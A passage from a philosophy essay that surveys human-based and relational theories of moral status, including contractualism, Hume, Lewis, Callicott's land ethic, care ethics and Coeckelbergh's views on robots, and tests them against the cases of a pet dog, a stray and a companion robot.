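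According to Carruthers, nothing similar follows for pets, because attachment to pets may not be universal and is rarely as strong. Most people think, for example, that parents should give up an animal that sets off a child's life-threatening allergy. Activists have used violence on behalf of animals, but they act on moral beliefs, which contractors have to set aside. Some societies have also practised infanticide or abandoned their old people without collapsing. Carruthers answers that religion and custom sustained these practices, and that the people were often close to starvation. Someone in that position may let another person die without denying that she matters.

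The stability argument works best for babies with devoted parents. If families had abandoned a small group of severely disabled people in an institution, excluding that group from the rules would not start a revolt. For them Carruthers has to rely on a second argument, that once a society excludes some human beings, unscrupulous people will try to exclude others. A simple rule that covers everyone is harder to abuse. This fear is reasonable, but both arguments justify protecting the people in the institution by what might otherwise happen to somebody else.

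He insists that the standing they receive is not second-class, whatever the contractors' reasons for granting it. This is the possibility raised earlier, that an agreement among rational agents can create duties to beings outside it. If contractors can grant this standing to infants, they could in principle grant it to dogs, and only facts about human attachment prevent them from doing so.

### Ownership and value

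A simpler argument, which needs no imaginary agreement, is that people already protect things such as cars and old trees because they own or value them, and that the same reasoning applies to a pet, a landscape or a robot.

One of the two doubts Coeckelbergh raised about this in 2010 is that people seem to need to know what a thing is before they can say what it's worth, so the argument still depends on difficult questions about the entity's nature. This is only partly right. An art collector does need to know whether a painting is a forgery. But someone can love looking at a tree without a theory of whether it has a point of view, and Ana can value her robot without knowing whether it feels anything.

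His more serious doubt is about how moral this kind of consideration is when its whole justification lies in the people who give it. Ownership is a perfectly good reason not to damage things, but if it were all that made beating a dog wrong, the owner would be free to beat it. The law already goes further. Mamak (2021), in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, notes that a farmer can lawfully kill his animals and still be punished for cruelty to them. The limit on what he may do to his own property must come from something other than his ownership.

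### Human interests against consideration

If the case for protecting something depends on human interests, those interests may also support protecting it less. Bryson (2010), a computer scientist, argues this about robots in *Robots Should Be Slaves*. She meant that robots should be servants that are not people, rather than people whom someone owns. In *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) explained that she had taken it for granted that no human being can be a slave.

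Bryson's argument is mostly about the harm to people of treating machines as more than tools. People have limited time and attention for social relationships, so giving them to a machine leaves less for one another. Companies and armies can also use a machine to avoid responsibility. When a train fails to stop at an unstaffed station early on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or to find the passengers a taxi. Similarly, if people blamed a military robot for a killing, its commanders would escape responsibility. Bryson accepts that a robot companion may do some isolated people good, but thinks most people should understand that robots are tools.

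She therefore argues that robot builders have a duty to make robots that nobody owes anything to. In her view, builders should mass-produce the bodies, back up the memories, and avoid a human appearance where they can, so that nobody would hesitate over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building. Mamak cites evidence that people might hesitate. In a study by Nielsen and colleagues, people who attributed feelings to a robot were less willing to sacrifice it to save a group of human beings. Mamak points out that failing to save the humans could be a crime.

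Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, agree that human welfare comes first but reject the word "slave". They argue that nobody can dehumanise a thing that was never human, and that robots are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. They compare a robot to the actor in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who pretended to be in pain while volunteers believed they were giving him electric shocks. Some volunteers suffered badly afterwards, but the actor suffered no injustice. Likewise, they argue, the only possible victims of robot "slavery" are the people who turn themselves into slave owners, and perhaps their society. They add that people should still look after artefacts, out of respect for those who made them or gave them as gifts.

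They object mainly that debates about robot rights distract people from the harm machines already do, such as biased decisions, surveillance in the home and badly paid work labelling data. In 2019 a delivery robot blocked a kerb ramp and trapped Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, in the road. They write that asking whether a ban would infringe the robot's rights is "like protecting the gun instead of the victim".

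Attention is plausibly limited, and Carruthers says much the same about animals. But none of these writers measures whether people who care about animals or robots do less for human beings. Someone who learns to notice one neglected group might become better at noticing others.

Both arguments about robots also depend on what robots are like. Bryson wants builders to make robots that do not suffer, which would be an odd requirement if a suffering robot had no claim on anyone. Birhane and van Dijk say in passing that animals, unlike robots, are beings to which people can grant or deny rights. They put human welfare first partly because they think a robot has no lived experience and so no welfare to weigh against it. Neither argument settles what Ana should do if her robot turns out to feel pain.

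### Personhood as a practical arrangement

Human interests can also be a reason to give machines a status. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community confers to solve its problems. The community can confer these rights and duties separately, so it could make an AI system liable to penalties without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

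Leibo and colleagues take one precedent from maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so courts allow claimants to sue the ship itself and can order its sale to pay them. An AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers might keep running for years after its owner's death, and if it then caused harm, a court could seize its funds. The other precedent is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which received legal personhood in 2017. Local Māori regard the river as an ancestor, and the law recognises their duty to care for it. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family coming to feel something similar about an AI system trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages.

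These are sensible ways to handle ships and rivers, but they don't establish moral status as defined here. A court arrests a ship for the sake of the people it has injured. Leibo and colleagues would not accept this as a criticism, since they think searching for what a person really is has little practical use. But they need to say for whom an arrangement must be useful. A community might find it useful to withdraw rights from an unpopular minority. Anyone who objects that this would be terrible for the minority is already counting the minority's interests, before the community has conferred anything.

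### A machine that could join the agreement

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that contractualism could in principle count an AI system that felt nothing as a person, with valid claims of its own and not merely on its owner's behalf. They start from Rawls's later work, in which anyone with two moral powers is a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice. These powers are the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, which lets someone form and pursue a view of what is worth having in life. They argue that an entity can have both powers without being sentient.

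They don't think current AI systems have these powers, or that future ones will acquire them by accident. Someone would probably have to design a system to have them in a stable form that lasts over time. They see four possible responses to the prospect:

- add sentience to Rawls's requirements;
- give up his conception of the person;
- give artificial persons the same rights as human beings;
- accept them as persons but work out afresh what such different persons would owe one another.

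Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour the last. They argue that the first two conflict with Rawls's aim of keeping disputed philosophical doctrines, including those about consciousness, out of the basis of political life.

This status is direct because it depends on what the machine can do, not on what anyone gains by protecting it. This also fits what Carruthers says about Martians. Contractualists base an entity's moral consideration on human beings only when the entity can't be a party to the agreement. They may therefore have to deny standing to a dog in agony and give it to a machine that feels nothing. Many people will take that as a reason to reject the theory, though a contractualist could keep the machine's claims and look for a better way to include the dog.

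### The two dogs and the robot again

Property rules protect Ana's dog and robot from Ben but not from Ana, and they don't protect the stray. On Carruthers's view, nobody in their society may torment the stray for fun, but the town may kill it if it becomes dangerous. Bryson would advise Ana to back up the robot's memory and not to worry about it.

The public-benefit argument is less settled, because its answer for the same dog depends on whose benefit counts and over how long. If only Ana, Ben and Chen count, and only this month, shooting the stray may be the cheapest way to keep it out of the bins. If the neighbours' children are fond of it, counting them may save it. Over ten years the town might do better to vaccinate and neuter its strays, or it might still be cheaper to kill them.

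The robot's effects on people's interests can also change over time. In its first year it may comfort Ana after a bereavement. If five years later she has stopped seeing her friends, the same attachment now harms her and them. If the robot's software keeps ordering goods in her name after she dies, her creditors may want it to be a legal person so that they can sue it.

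## Theories that ground moral status in human sentiment

People who stop a man from kicking a stray dog usually do so because they feel sorry for the dog, not because they are concerned about his character or the town's budget. On a human-emotion view, such feelings help explain why the dog has moral status at all. But feelings can play several roles in morality, and in most of them the dog's moral status doesn't depend on what anyone feels.

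### Four jobs for a feeling

Suppose Ana sees Ben kick the stray, feels pity and anger, and says that he has wronged it. Her feelings could be doing any of four jobs:

- They may *cause* her judgement, if she would never have given the stray a thought without them.
- They may be *evidence* for it. If people mostly feel pity where there is pain, her pity is a sign that the dog is in pain.
- They may *make it true* that the dog has moral status, if the dog counts because people feel for it or would feel for it.
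- They may be *what the judgement consists in*, if Ana is expressing her pity and anger and not describing any fact.

Moral status depends on human feelings only if those feelings make it true that something has moral status. Showing that pity caused someone's judgement about moral status does not by itself show whether the judgement is right. If feelings are only evidence that something has moral status, they are a criterion for it rather than its ground.

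Expressivism, the view that moral judgements consist of feelings, is a theory about what people are doing when they call an act wrong. It is the view most easily mistaken for a human-emotion view, but an expressivist doesn't have to think that disapproval makes the act wrong, and so can hold an entity-based view of dogs. Simon Blackburn, who defends a view of this kind, holds that kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them. Saying that it is wrong because people disapprove would express a different and rather unpleasant attitude, that kicking dogs would be fine if everyone stopped minding.

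### Hume on sympathy

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave feeling the central place in morality, first in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). By "sympathy" he meant the way feelings pass from one person to another, which is closer to what people now call empathy than to pity. In Coventry and Hiller's account, *Hume on Animals and the Rest of Nature*, I see your tears and form an idea of your grief. If the idea is vivid enough, it turns into grief, and I feel some of what you feel. How vivid it becomes depends on how much you resemble me, how near you are in space and time, and whether we have ties such as kinship.

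In Hume's account, sympathy leads to moral judgement but is distinct from it. He defines a virtue as any quality of mind that "gives to a spectator the pleasing sentiment of approbation" (quoted in Partridge 1996, *Ecological Morality and Non-Moral Sentiments*). A spectator who thinks about a cruel person's actions shares the pain of the victims, and so comes to disapprove of that person. The victims can include animals, such as dogs. Hume thought that animals feel love, fear and grief, that they can reason, and that they sympathise with one another.

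This is mainly a theory about character, and Hume is less generous about what people owe to animals. He imagines rational creatures who live among human beings but are too weak to resist them. The "laws of humanity" would require people to treat these creatures gently, but people would not owe them justice. Hume says that human beings plainly stand in the same relation to animals. Coventry and Hiller point out that justice for Hume is mostly about property, so he may only mean that animals can't own things. Korsgaard is still concerned, because the laws of humanity do not clearly forbid people to use animals however is convenient.

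Philosophers disagree about the role Hume gave to feeling in morality. Carter notes that they commonly read him as denying that moral claims are true or false, which would make him something like an expressivist. Others stress his comparison of virtue and vice with colours and sounds. Their reading, unlike the first, makes moral facts depend on feeling. On this view, a trait is vicious if it would arouse disapproval in human beings who consider it properly, much as a thing is red if it would look red to people in good light.

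### Correcting for distance and partiality

If judgement simply followed sympathy, Ana would think it much worse to kick her own dog than to kick the stray, and a stranger would think neither very bad. Hume answers that people learn to correct their sympathies, as they learn to allow for distance when a faraway tower looks small. If they didn't, they would constantly contradict each other and could hardly talk about character. So they take up what he calls the general point of view, considering an act or trait "without reference to our particular interest" and asking how it would strike anyone.

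Coventry and Hiller use the general point of view to extend Hume's ethics to animals that nobody knows. Julia Driver, another defender of Hume, bases duties to help animals on the kind of social relationship people have with pets and livestock, which leaves wild animals with only a claim not to be hurt. Coventry and Hiller reply that pets and wild animals differ only in their closeness, resemblance and causal ties to people, and that the general point of view should correct for these differences. They conclude that people may have a duty to do something about the rabbits that suffer in cosmetics testing.

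But sympathy works through resemblance. A human spectator who corrects only for her distance from other animals will still share a rabbit's fear more easily than a fish's, and so will keep a bias towards mammals. If she also corrects for resemblance, she will end up trying to sympathise equally with everything that feels, and her verdicts will then be hard to distinguish from those of someone who thinks sentience grounds moral status.

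Hume also admitted that feelings don't always follow the correction, and that people sometimes correct only their language. Ana may say that kicking the stray is just as bad as kicking her own dog, but feel much worse when her own dog is kicked. So it matters whether moral status depends on her actual feelings or on corrected ones.

His friend Adam Smith developed the idea of correction further in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Smith thinks that people sympathise by imagining themselves in another's situation. To judge a reaction, they ask whether an impartial spectator, someone who knows the facts and has no stake in the matter, would go along with it. Smith imagines a man in Europe who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man is sorry but sleeps soundly, whereas he would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger in the morning. Yet he would be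 horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those lives to save the finger. Smith's explanation is that the man has learned to see himself as a spectator would, as one person among many. He thinks benevolence is too weak to explain the man's horror.

Impartiality doesn't determine who belongs in the multitude. A spectator can be fair between Ana and Ben while leaving out the dog. Imagination may lead the spectator to include the dog, since anyone can imagine being kicked, but it can also lead the spectator to include things that feel nothing. Smith says that people sympathise even with the dead, by picturing themselves conscious in the grave, and he calls this an illusion. Somebody who pities Ana's robot may be under a similar illusion. That depends on whether the robot feels anything, which the spectator can't learn by being impartial.

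### Lewis's formula

The American philosopher David Lewis put the idea that value depends on corrected human responses into an exact form. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of a paper from 1989, gives a definition that comes to this:

*x is a value if and only if, in conditions C, we are disposed to value x.*

A disposition is a tendency that shows itself in the right circumstances. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and something can likewise be a value even if nobody values it yet. The rest of the theory depends on how one fills in the formula, and *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021) sets out most of Lewis's answers.

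Lewis holds that to value something is to want to want it. A smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes desires smoking without valuing it. People can value only what they can desire, and Lewis treats every desire as a desire to be a certain way oneself, which includes living in a certain kind of world. So a dog can't be a value in his sense, but being kind to dogs can, and so can living in a world where dogs don't suffer.

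In conditions C, a person has imaginative acquaintance with the thing, meaning that they vividly imagine what it would be like for it to come about. This is a sensible definition because it uses no moral words. If C meant "conditions in which people value the right things", the formula would be true but useless.

"We" covers whoever shares the disposition, so its scope can vary, and in the limiting case it covers only the speaker. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, considers what to say if people's dispositions do not converge.

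Lewis offers the "if and only if" formula as a definition, which suggests that values would change if human psychology did. He denies that his theory quite implies this, but adds that "it comes too close for comfort". He also denies that it makes people infallible about values, because they can be wrong about what they would value in the right conditions, just as they can be wrong about whether a glass would break.

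Lewis was analysing value in general. Michael Smith (1989) points out that a theory of right action would have to be derived from a theory of value, along with other things, and the same goes for moral status. The natural adaptation would be:

*x has moral status if and only if, in conditions C, we are disposed to care about x for its own sake.*

Nobody loves the stray, so it has no moral status on a theory based on the feelings people actually have. On the adapted theory, it has moral status now if Ana, Ben and Chen would care about it after properly imagining its life. The robot is a harder case, because Chen's mild fondness might grow if he imagined the robot as lonely, or vanish if he learned that it had no experiences to imagine. If C requires him to know which is true, the theory can't settle the robot's status without answering the question about machine minds that human-based views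 were meant to avoid.

Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, accepts that people find out what has value by getting clear about a thing and seeing whether they respond to it, but this doesn't show that value *consists* in the response. The dispositional theory also implies, oddly, that nothing could be valuable unless people were disposed to value it. Lewis thought this a strength. He argued that people ignore the possibility of something valuable that they are not disposed to value because there is no such possibility, and that anyone who disagrees should describe a case in detail. Svavarsdóttir looks to theology for such a case, since believers seem able to suppose that God values something no human being would ever be disposed to value. She concludes that Lewis has not captured the ordinary concept of value, though his theory might be worth adopting as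 a reform of it.

She also asks why a man who is questioning his commitments should care what he is disposed to value. She suggests that he wants to go through the thinking and feeling that lead to the answer, as well as to have the answer itself, just as a reader starting a thriller wonders who did it but doesn't want to be told. This is an attractive account of self-examination, but it is less help to the stray, which needs Ben to reach the right answer whether or not he enjoys the search.

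### The land ethic

J. Baird Callicott's defence of the "land ethic" is the fullest attempt to ground the moral status of non-human things in human sentiment. Aldo Leopold, an American conservationist, sketched this ethic in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949). The ethic extends moral concern to soils, waters, plants and animals, and to the "biotic community" they form. Its central rule is to judge acts by whether they help preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of that community.

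Callicott's *The land ethic* traces this back through Charles Darwin to Hume and Smith. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin asked how morality could have evolved if selfish individuals leave more descendants. His answer began with the affection between parents and offspring, which helps the young to survive. Where the affection spread to siblings and cousins, larger groups could stay together, defend themselves and find food. Early humans needed such groups, and no group lasts long if its members murder and rob one another, so natural selection favoured social feelings. Once people had language and enough intelligence to see which acts destroy a society, they turned those feelings into rules. As clans merged into tribes and tribes into nations, sympathy spread with them, until only "an artificial barrier" kept it from reaching all of humanity.

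On Callicott's account, Leopold's addition came from the ecologist Charles Elton, who described plants and animals as members of a community with different roles. If people feel loyal to the communities they belong to, and ecology teaches them that they belong to this one too, their loyalty should extend to it. Millstein argues that Callicott misreads Leopold. She thinks Leopold drew on Darwin's ecology and not on Darwin's ethics, so the land ethic rests on the interdependence of living things and not on moral sentiments. If she is right, the sentiment theory is more Callicott's than Leopold's.

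Callicott explicitly holds that feeling makes value exist. In his view, there is no value without someone to value things, and words such as "good" and "wrong" would cease to apply if all human consciousness disappeared. People project value onto wolves and forests, but that value need not be value *for* people. Coventry and Hiller report his distinction between value that human beings generate and value that centres on human beings. A mother's love, for example, comes from the mother but is directed at her child. The distinction matters to Callicott because, as he argues in *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, if nature had no value for its own sake, environmental ethics would just be ordinary ethics between human beings, applied to rivers and trees.

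Basing moral status on feeling also lets Callicott protect things that many other theories can't. He doesn't think that an ecosystem has interests, so on DeGrazia's account it could have no moral status. He admits that we can't sympathize with an ecosystem either, because it has no feelings to share. He relies instead on sentiments such as patriotism, which are directed at a whole group.

The land ethic protects ecological wholes better than individuals. It supports the common conservation practice of saving a rare plant by killing the feral animals that eat it, and the stray might well be one of those animals. It might also seem to support killing people, since more than six billion of them (Callicott's figure) threaten the rest of the community. The philosopher William Aiken concluded from it that "massive human diebacks would be good". Callicott replies that the land ethic adds to older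 duties and does not replace them. When duties conflict, those of older and closer communities normally come first, though a much stronger interest can outweigh them. Matzke (2003), in *A Pluralistic Humean Environmental Ethic*, thinks that this reply overcorrects and leaves ecosystems with too little protection.

### From liking a community to having a duty to it

Callicott's central argument is short:

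1. People generally have a positive attitude towards the communities they belong to.
2. Ecology has shown that the natural environment is one of those communities.
3. So people ought to preserve its integrity, stability and beauty.

Lo (2001), in *A Humean Argument for the Land Ethic?*, objects that this is neither Hume's argument nor a good one. Callicott needs step 1 to describe a concern for the community itself, over and above its members. Lo finds no such concern in Hume, who thought that a mind was nothing over and above its perceptions and compared it to a commonwealth. Callicott can point to passages where Hume speaks of a "publick affection" and says that the interests of society matter to people on their own account. Callicott's fullest answer on the history is in *My Reply*, which responds to Partridge and to John Barkdull, a critic who works from Adam Smith. There he notes that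 Smith, too, took Hume to believe in a natural love of society. He adds that the details don't matter much, because he borrowed a general approach to ethics and never meant to follow Hume on every point. That seems fair, since the theory could be sound even if Hume would not have accepted it.

Lo's other, more damaging objection is that the argument moves from claims about how things are (steps 1 and 2) to a claim about what people ought to do (step 3). Callicott defends this move by comparing it with ordinary advice: smoking damages your health, and you care about your health, so you ought not to smoke. He grants that this may not be a strict deduction, but thinks it is a good practical argument by Hume's standards. Lo answers that the passage Callicott cites is only about how reason influences behaviour. Hume says there that reason can show people how to get what they want, not that they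 ought to get it.

Lo then applies the same form of argument to Hamlet. The king wants Hamlet to drink the poisoned wine. If he stops the queen from drinking it, Hamlet won't drink it either. By this argument, the king ought not to stop her. The advice about smoking sounds better only because most people think that people *ought* to care about their health, and once that premise is stated, the argument no longer goes from "is" to "ought". Partridge makes the same point about communities with the example of Adolf Eichmann, whose positive attitude towards Nazi society justified nothing.

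Callicott had already offered a different account of how feelings can bind people. His *Reply* (1990) to the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette compares moral norms to body temperature. A temperature of 98.6 degrees Fahrenheit describes healthy people, and doctors also use it to tell when something is wrong. Similarly, the moral sentiments of normal human beings both describe our species and set a standard. Callicott (1992) adds in *Can a theory of moral sentiments support a genuinely normative environmental ethic?* that because everyone shares these sentiments, they can supply a "consensus of feeling" that serves the purpose other philosophers assign to reason.

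Callicott can therefore respond to the case of the king, whose wish to see Hamlet dead is not one of the sentiments that hold societies together. But a temperature of 104 is bad because of what it does to the patient, not because it is unusual, so Callicott needs to explain what is bad about lacking the normal sentiments. If he answers that a person without them would have weakened an ancestral tribe, his standard would permit too much, because indifference to strangers may be as natural as loyalty to neighbours. Darwin observed that crimes which brought "everlasting infamy" within the tribe aroused no such feeling when the victims were outsiders.

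### Whether the feelings reach a forest

Partridge agrees with Callicott that an environmental ethic must explain what would motivate people to follow it, but thinks Hume's sentiments would work against such an ethic. Gratitude, esteem, shame and indignation are feelings about persons, and Hume wrote that people can never love or hate inanimate objects. Someone guided by such feelings will side with the logger's family against the old forest, and with the abalone fishermen against the sea otters.

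Partridge also doubts that calling nature a community can redirect moral sentiments towards it. Members of a human community can respect one another's claims and demand the same in return. My neighbour cares how I treat his property, so I respect his wishes and expect him to respect mine, but a redwood doesn't care how anyone treats it. A well-informed person would know about this difference as well as the similarities ecologists describe. Partridge would rather look to wonder and delight in nature, which he thinks human beings may have inherited because they evolved surrounded by it. He doesn't count these as moral sentiments, and he concedes that there is little evidence for their origin.

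Callicott replies that evolution gave people a capacity for moral feeling without fixing what they feel it for. Similarly, people inherit the capacity for fear but learn to fear "ghosts and gamma rays, germs and gremlins". They have also learned to respect nation-states and universal human rights, which meant nothing to their remote ancestors. So Hume's list of the objects of moral feeling need not be final.

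This is convincing as psychology, and it answers the claim that people *can't* have moral feelings about a forest. But the comparison with fear also shows that Callicott needs to explain what makes a forest worth respecting. Gamma rays are worth fearing because they are dangerous, unlike gremlins, which don't exist. If a forest is worth respecting because of something about it, such as the way its parts depend on one another, then respect responds to value that was already there, and feeling is again evidence of value rather than its source. If it is nothing about the forest, then teaching people to respect it is no more correct than teaching them to respect car parks. Callicott has to answer that a forest is a proper object of respect because human beings naturally respond to communities once they recognise them.

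Recognising biotic communities is not simple either. Many ecologists have given up the view that nature is a stable, tightly organised whole, and Callicott has changed his theory accordingly. He suggests replacing Leopold's rule with one that permits people to disturb a biotic community only on the spatial and temporal scales of normal natural disturbances. He adds that human communities are also ill-defined and changeable, yet nobody concludes that people owe them nothing. This is a good reply to critics who think ecosystems are too loosely organised to count as communities, but it doesn't answer Partridge's point about the redwood.

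### Relativism and human uniformity

If value comes from feeling, it is not obvious that people who see only timber in an old-growth forest are making a mistake. Callicott gives two answers. First, he argues that human beings share an evolved nature, so their feelings can differ only so far. Second, he argues that many of the remaining differences come from false or incomplete beliefs, which evidence can correct. These include some cultural differences, because cultures shape what people respect partly through beliefs about the world.

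His main example is Leopold's change of mind about wolves. Leopold had approved of hunting them, which meant more deer. Then he saw deer multiply and strip the vegetation on mountains without wolves, and he decided that the hunting was wrong. Coventry and Hiller explain that this lets Callicott treat a moral disagreement as a factual one, in which a hunter who has never seen a ruined mountain lacks relevant knowledge.

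Leopold plainly cared about the mountain before he learned what wolves did for it, so the new facts showed him how to protect something he already valued. A timber company, by contrast, may know exactly what a clear-cut will do and go ahead anyway. To show that the company is mistaken by its own standards, Callicott would have to say which fact it has overlooked.

Coventry and Hiller, who support his view, suspect that he may be too optimistic, given how differently people in different places and periods have valued nature. They report his Darwinian explanation of why agreement should be possible. On this account, people who ruined their surroundings left fewer descendants, so a wish to see nature flourish should have become part of human inheritance. But selection could have led people to protect their surroundings by making them prudent about food and water. It could also have favoured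 people who used up one valley and moved to the next. Matzke abandons universal agreement and argues that the shared experience of human life rules out some moral views while leaving several others acceptable.

Callicott's reply to relativism does not require people to agree now. It requires three things about human beings:

1. Nearly everyone inherits the same basic moral sentiments, including one directed at a community as a whole.
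2. Where people direct these sentiments at different things, the reason is a difference in belief that better evidence would remove. It is not that temperament, upbringing or self-interest has shaped their feelings directly.
3. Among people with the same correct beliefs, the sentiments are about equally strong, compared with one another and with other motives. Otherwise two people could both feel loyal to a forest, and one would still sell it.

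The comparison with body temperature supports at most the first of these. People can share a capacity to feel loyalty and still disagree permanently about what deserves it, just as they share a capacity for language but speak thousands of different ones. Callicott also limits his claim to what all "psychologically normal" human beings inherit. This is reasonable if psychologists can identify normal people without considering their feelings about nature. But if indifference to nature is itself enough to make someone abnormal, nothing could count against the theory. If normality is judged independently, lasting disagreement between people who know the same facts and have imagined them equally well would count against the theory, but disagreement between people who know little ecology would not.

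## Attachment and relationship as sources of moral standing

Hume and Callicott base moral status on what human beings are disposed to feel, whereas relational theorists look at the actual history between a person and an animal or a machine. Ana has fed and walked her own dog for years but has never had anything to do with the stray. On an entity-based view, this history can't affect either animal's moral status. Relational theorists think it can, though they disagree about how.

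### Care ethics and the stranger

Care ethics, which feminist philosophers developed in the 1980s, models moral life on relations such as that between parent and child, whereas older theories start from rights or total welfare. In *Caring* (1984), the American philosopher Nel Noddings describes a person who cares as paying close attention to the other and wanting to act for the other's sake. The other receives the care and responds to it, as a baby does by settling when picked up. Noddings holds that obligation begins in such encounters, when a person feels that she must respond to someone's need.

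This does not require love or long acquaintance, because a stranger who knocks at the door can create an obligation. But Noddings denied that she was obliged to care for starving children in Africa, since she could not complete the relation with them without abandoning people she already had to look after. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, notes that critics routinely object to how care ethics treats distant strangers, human or not. Noddings later gave more weight to caring *about* distant people, as a motive for supporting just institutions.

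On Noddings's 1984 view, Ana owes care to her own dog and would owe something to a stray that turned up hungry at her door, but she would owe nothing to an identical stray in the next town. This is close to how most people live, but the other dog is just as hungry even though Ana hasn't met it. A defender can answer that Noddings is describing what particular people have to do, and that somebody in the next town will meet the dog, but sometimes nobody does.

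Care ethics depends less on human feeling than it may seem, because a caring relation is incomplete until the other responds. When Ana's robot wags its tail as she strokes it, whether it has received her care or only moved depends on what the robot is like. As Sætra points out, the relational theories philosophers have developed for robots drop this requirement of mutuality and require only the human's side of the relation.

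### Coeckelbergh's turn to appearances

Coeckelbergh set out the best known of these theories in 2010, after criticising the alternatives. He thought direct arguments were too demanding to be useful, since no robot was conscious or sentient, and trees aren't either. They are also hard to apply to infants and sleeping people, who lack some of the capacities said to matter. In his view, people can't agree which capacity matters or prove that a particular entity has it. And because direct arguments are about individuals considered one at a time, they leave out the relationships and societies in which people come to treat something as mattering.

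The complaint about the high bar is weak on its own. A theory that gives a lawnmower no moral status has answered the question, and only someone who already expects robots to have it will find the answer useless. The complaint about proof is harder to dismiss, and he responds to it in much of his own proposal.

He also objected that indirect arguments based on virtue give people a reason to be compassionate without specifying towards what. Someone might develop all the compassion that a good life requires by being kind to a single pet, and ignore every other animal. He doubted that such arguments were really moral, for the same reason he doubted arguments from ownership.

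Coeckelbergh's alternative still uses features such as intelligence or signs of distress, but only as people experience them. He took this idea from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, which holds that consciousness is always directed at something and that people know objects only as they appear. On this view, moral significance lies in the relation between a robot and its owner, not in the robot alone or in the owner's mind. That relation depends on a wider setting, such as a household or an industry. A robot arm that welds cars and a robot that keeps an old man company could deserve different treatment even if they ran on the same processor, because they have different places in human life. The theory therefore gives no general answer about "robot rights", though Coeckelbergh suggested that some robots might have weaker, "soft" rights because they take part in social life.

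Coeckelbergh recommends the same approach to animals. He thinks people should start by comparing how they live with pigs in the meat industry and how they live with pets, rather than by asking what kind of animal a pig is. The comparison is uncomfortable, as he intends, but it doesn't show which relation ought to change, since people could treat pigs more like pets or pets more like pigs. The usual reason for preferring the first is that pigs suffer on factory farms, which is a fact about pigs. Coeckelbergh can reply that the suffering is apparent to anyone who spends time with them, but then the relation seems to matter because it lets people notice the suffering.

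Coeckelbergh (2013) observes in *The Moral Standing of Machines* that people stroke Paro, a robot seal for elderly people, talk to it as they would to a baby and take care not to drop it, even when they know it is a machine. On the direct approach, this looks like a simple mistake. Coeckelbergh wants to understand how the robot comes to appear this way, and he treats "mere machine" as one more way of seeing it that isn't automatically right. He also warns that a theory that just listed an entity's relations, as older theories listed its properties, would be equally dogmatic. Some ways of seeing may be better than others, but people have to judge this in particular situations.

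This explains why people cuddle Paro, but it does little to establish whether they owe it anything. Coeckelbergh later acknowledged that caring about a teddy bear doesn't at first sight seem to justify giving the bear moral standing.

### Four conditions for indirect standing

In 2021 he tried to close the gap with four conditions, taking Kant's old dog as his model. He holds that any one of them is enough to give a robot "indirect moral standing":

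- Other people would see someone who mistreated the robot as a bad person, or as likely to harm human beings. He gives the parallel case of a person who tortures an octopus, whom others would not trust in a room with their child.
- A user has become attached to the robot and feels empathy for it. A visitor should not hit a care robot that comforts a patient, out of respect for the patient's feelings.
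- The robot is a partner in some joint activity that ought to continue. His comparisons are a child's game with a dog and a blind person's reliance on a guide dog.
- A user seriously doubts whether the robot has moral standing. Someone who meets an agent online and can't tell whether it is human should not press a button that would destroy it.

Unlike Kant's causal argument, the condition about character can apply without evidence that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people. But what counts as virtuous depends partly on how other people see the act, so the condition doesn't protect the stray in a town where everyone kicks strays and nobody thinks worse of those who do.

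The condition about joint activity protects a guide dog only while it works. Once the dog is too old to work, its owner no longer needs it, which is the situation of the dog in Kant's lecture. Coeckelbergh could still protect the old dog by appealing to its owner's attachment or to what shooting it would show about the owner. He needs several conditions because none of them covers every case.

Doubt is a different kind of reason. Coeckelbergh calls the argument from doubt indirect because it begins with a human being's uncertainty. But the user is uncertain whether the robot matters in its own right, and caution makes sense only if the user could be wrong about that. Coeckelbergh supports his argument by pointing to past mistakes about animals and people of other skin colours. Human doubt is therefore a criterion for moral standing, and any ground for that standing would be in the entity.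 Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, describe Sebo as arguing for the moral status of AI from a high probability that it can be sentient. They treat this as an example of the properties-based approach, although it is very close to Coeckelbergh's own argument from doubt.

### On whose behalf attachment counts

Suppose Ben kicks Ana's robot. Under the attachment condition, he shouldn't have, because Ana cares about the robot and he has to respect Ana. The claim against Ben is hers and the robot is only what it is about, so if he apologises, it should be to her. If she had given him permission, this reason not to kick the robot wouldn't have applied. If she gets bored with the robot and throws it out, she doesn't violate any duty to it.

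Ana's dog is in the same position with respect to this condition. Ben has a reason not to hurt the dog for as long as Ana loves it, and would need some other reason if she stopped. Ben's duty is indirect in Svoboda's sense, because he owes it to Ana. Coeckelbergh would accept this, because he says that the human being is what matters in such cases.

The condition does explain how one person's bond with an animal can give reasons to strangers, which is a problem for theories based on relationships. Ben can take Ana's feelings into account without sharing them. But he then has a reason to act for Ana's sake, not the animal's. "Indirect moral standing" therefore means protection, and an entity could have a great deal of it without having any moral status.

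Ana may have a claim to her dog's safety as well as a claim against being upset. She wants her dog to *be* safe, which is different from wanting to believe that it is. If Ben secretly swapped the dog for a perfect double, she would never be distressed, but he would still have wronged her. Attachment can therefore protect an animal even when its owner will never find out what happened to it. It does not protect the stray, because nobody is attached to it.

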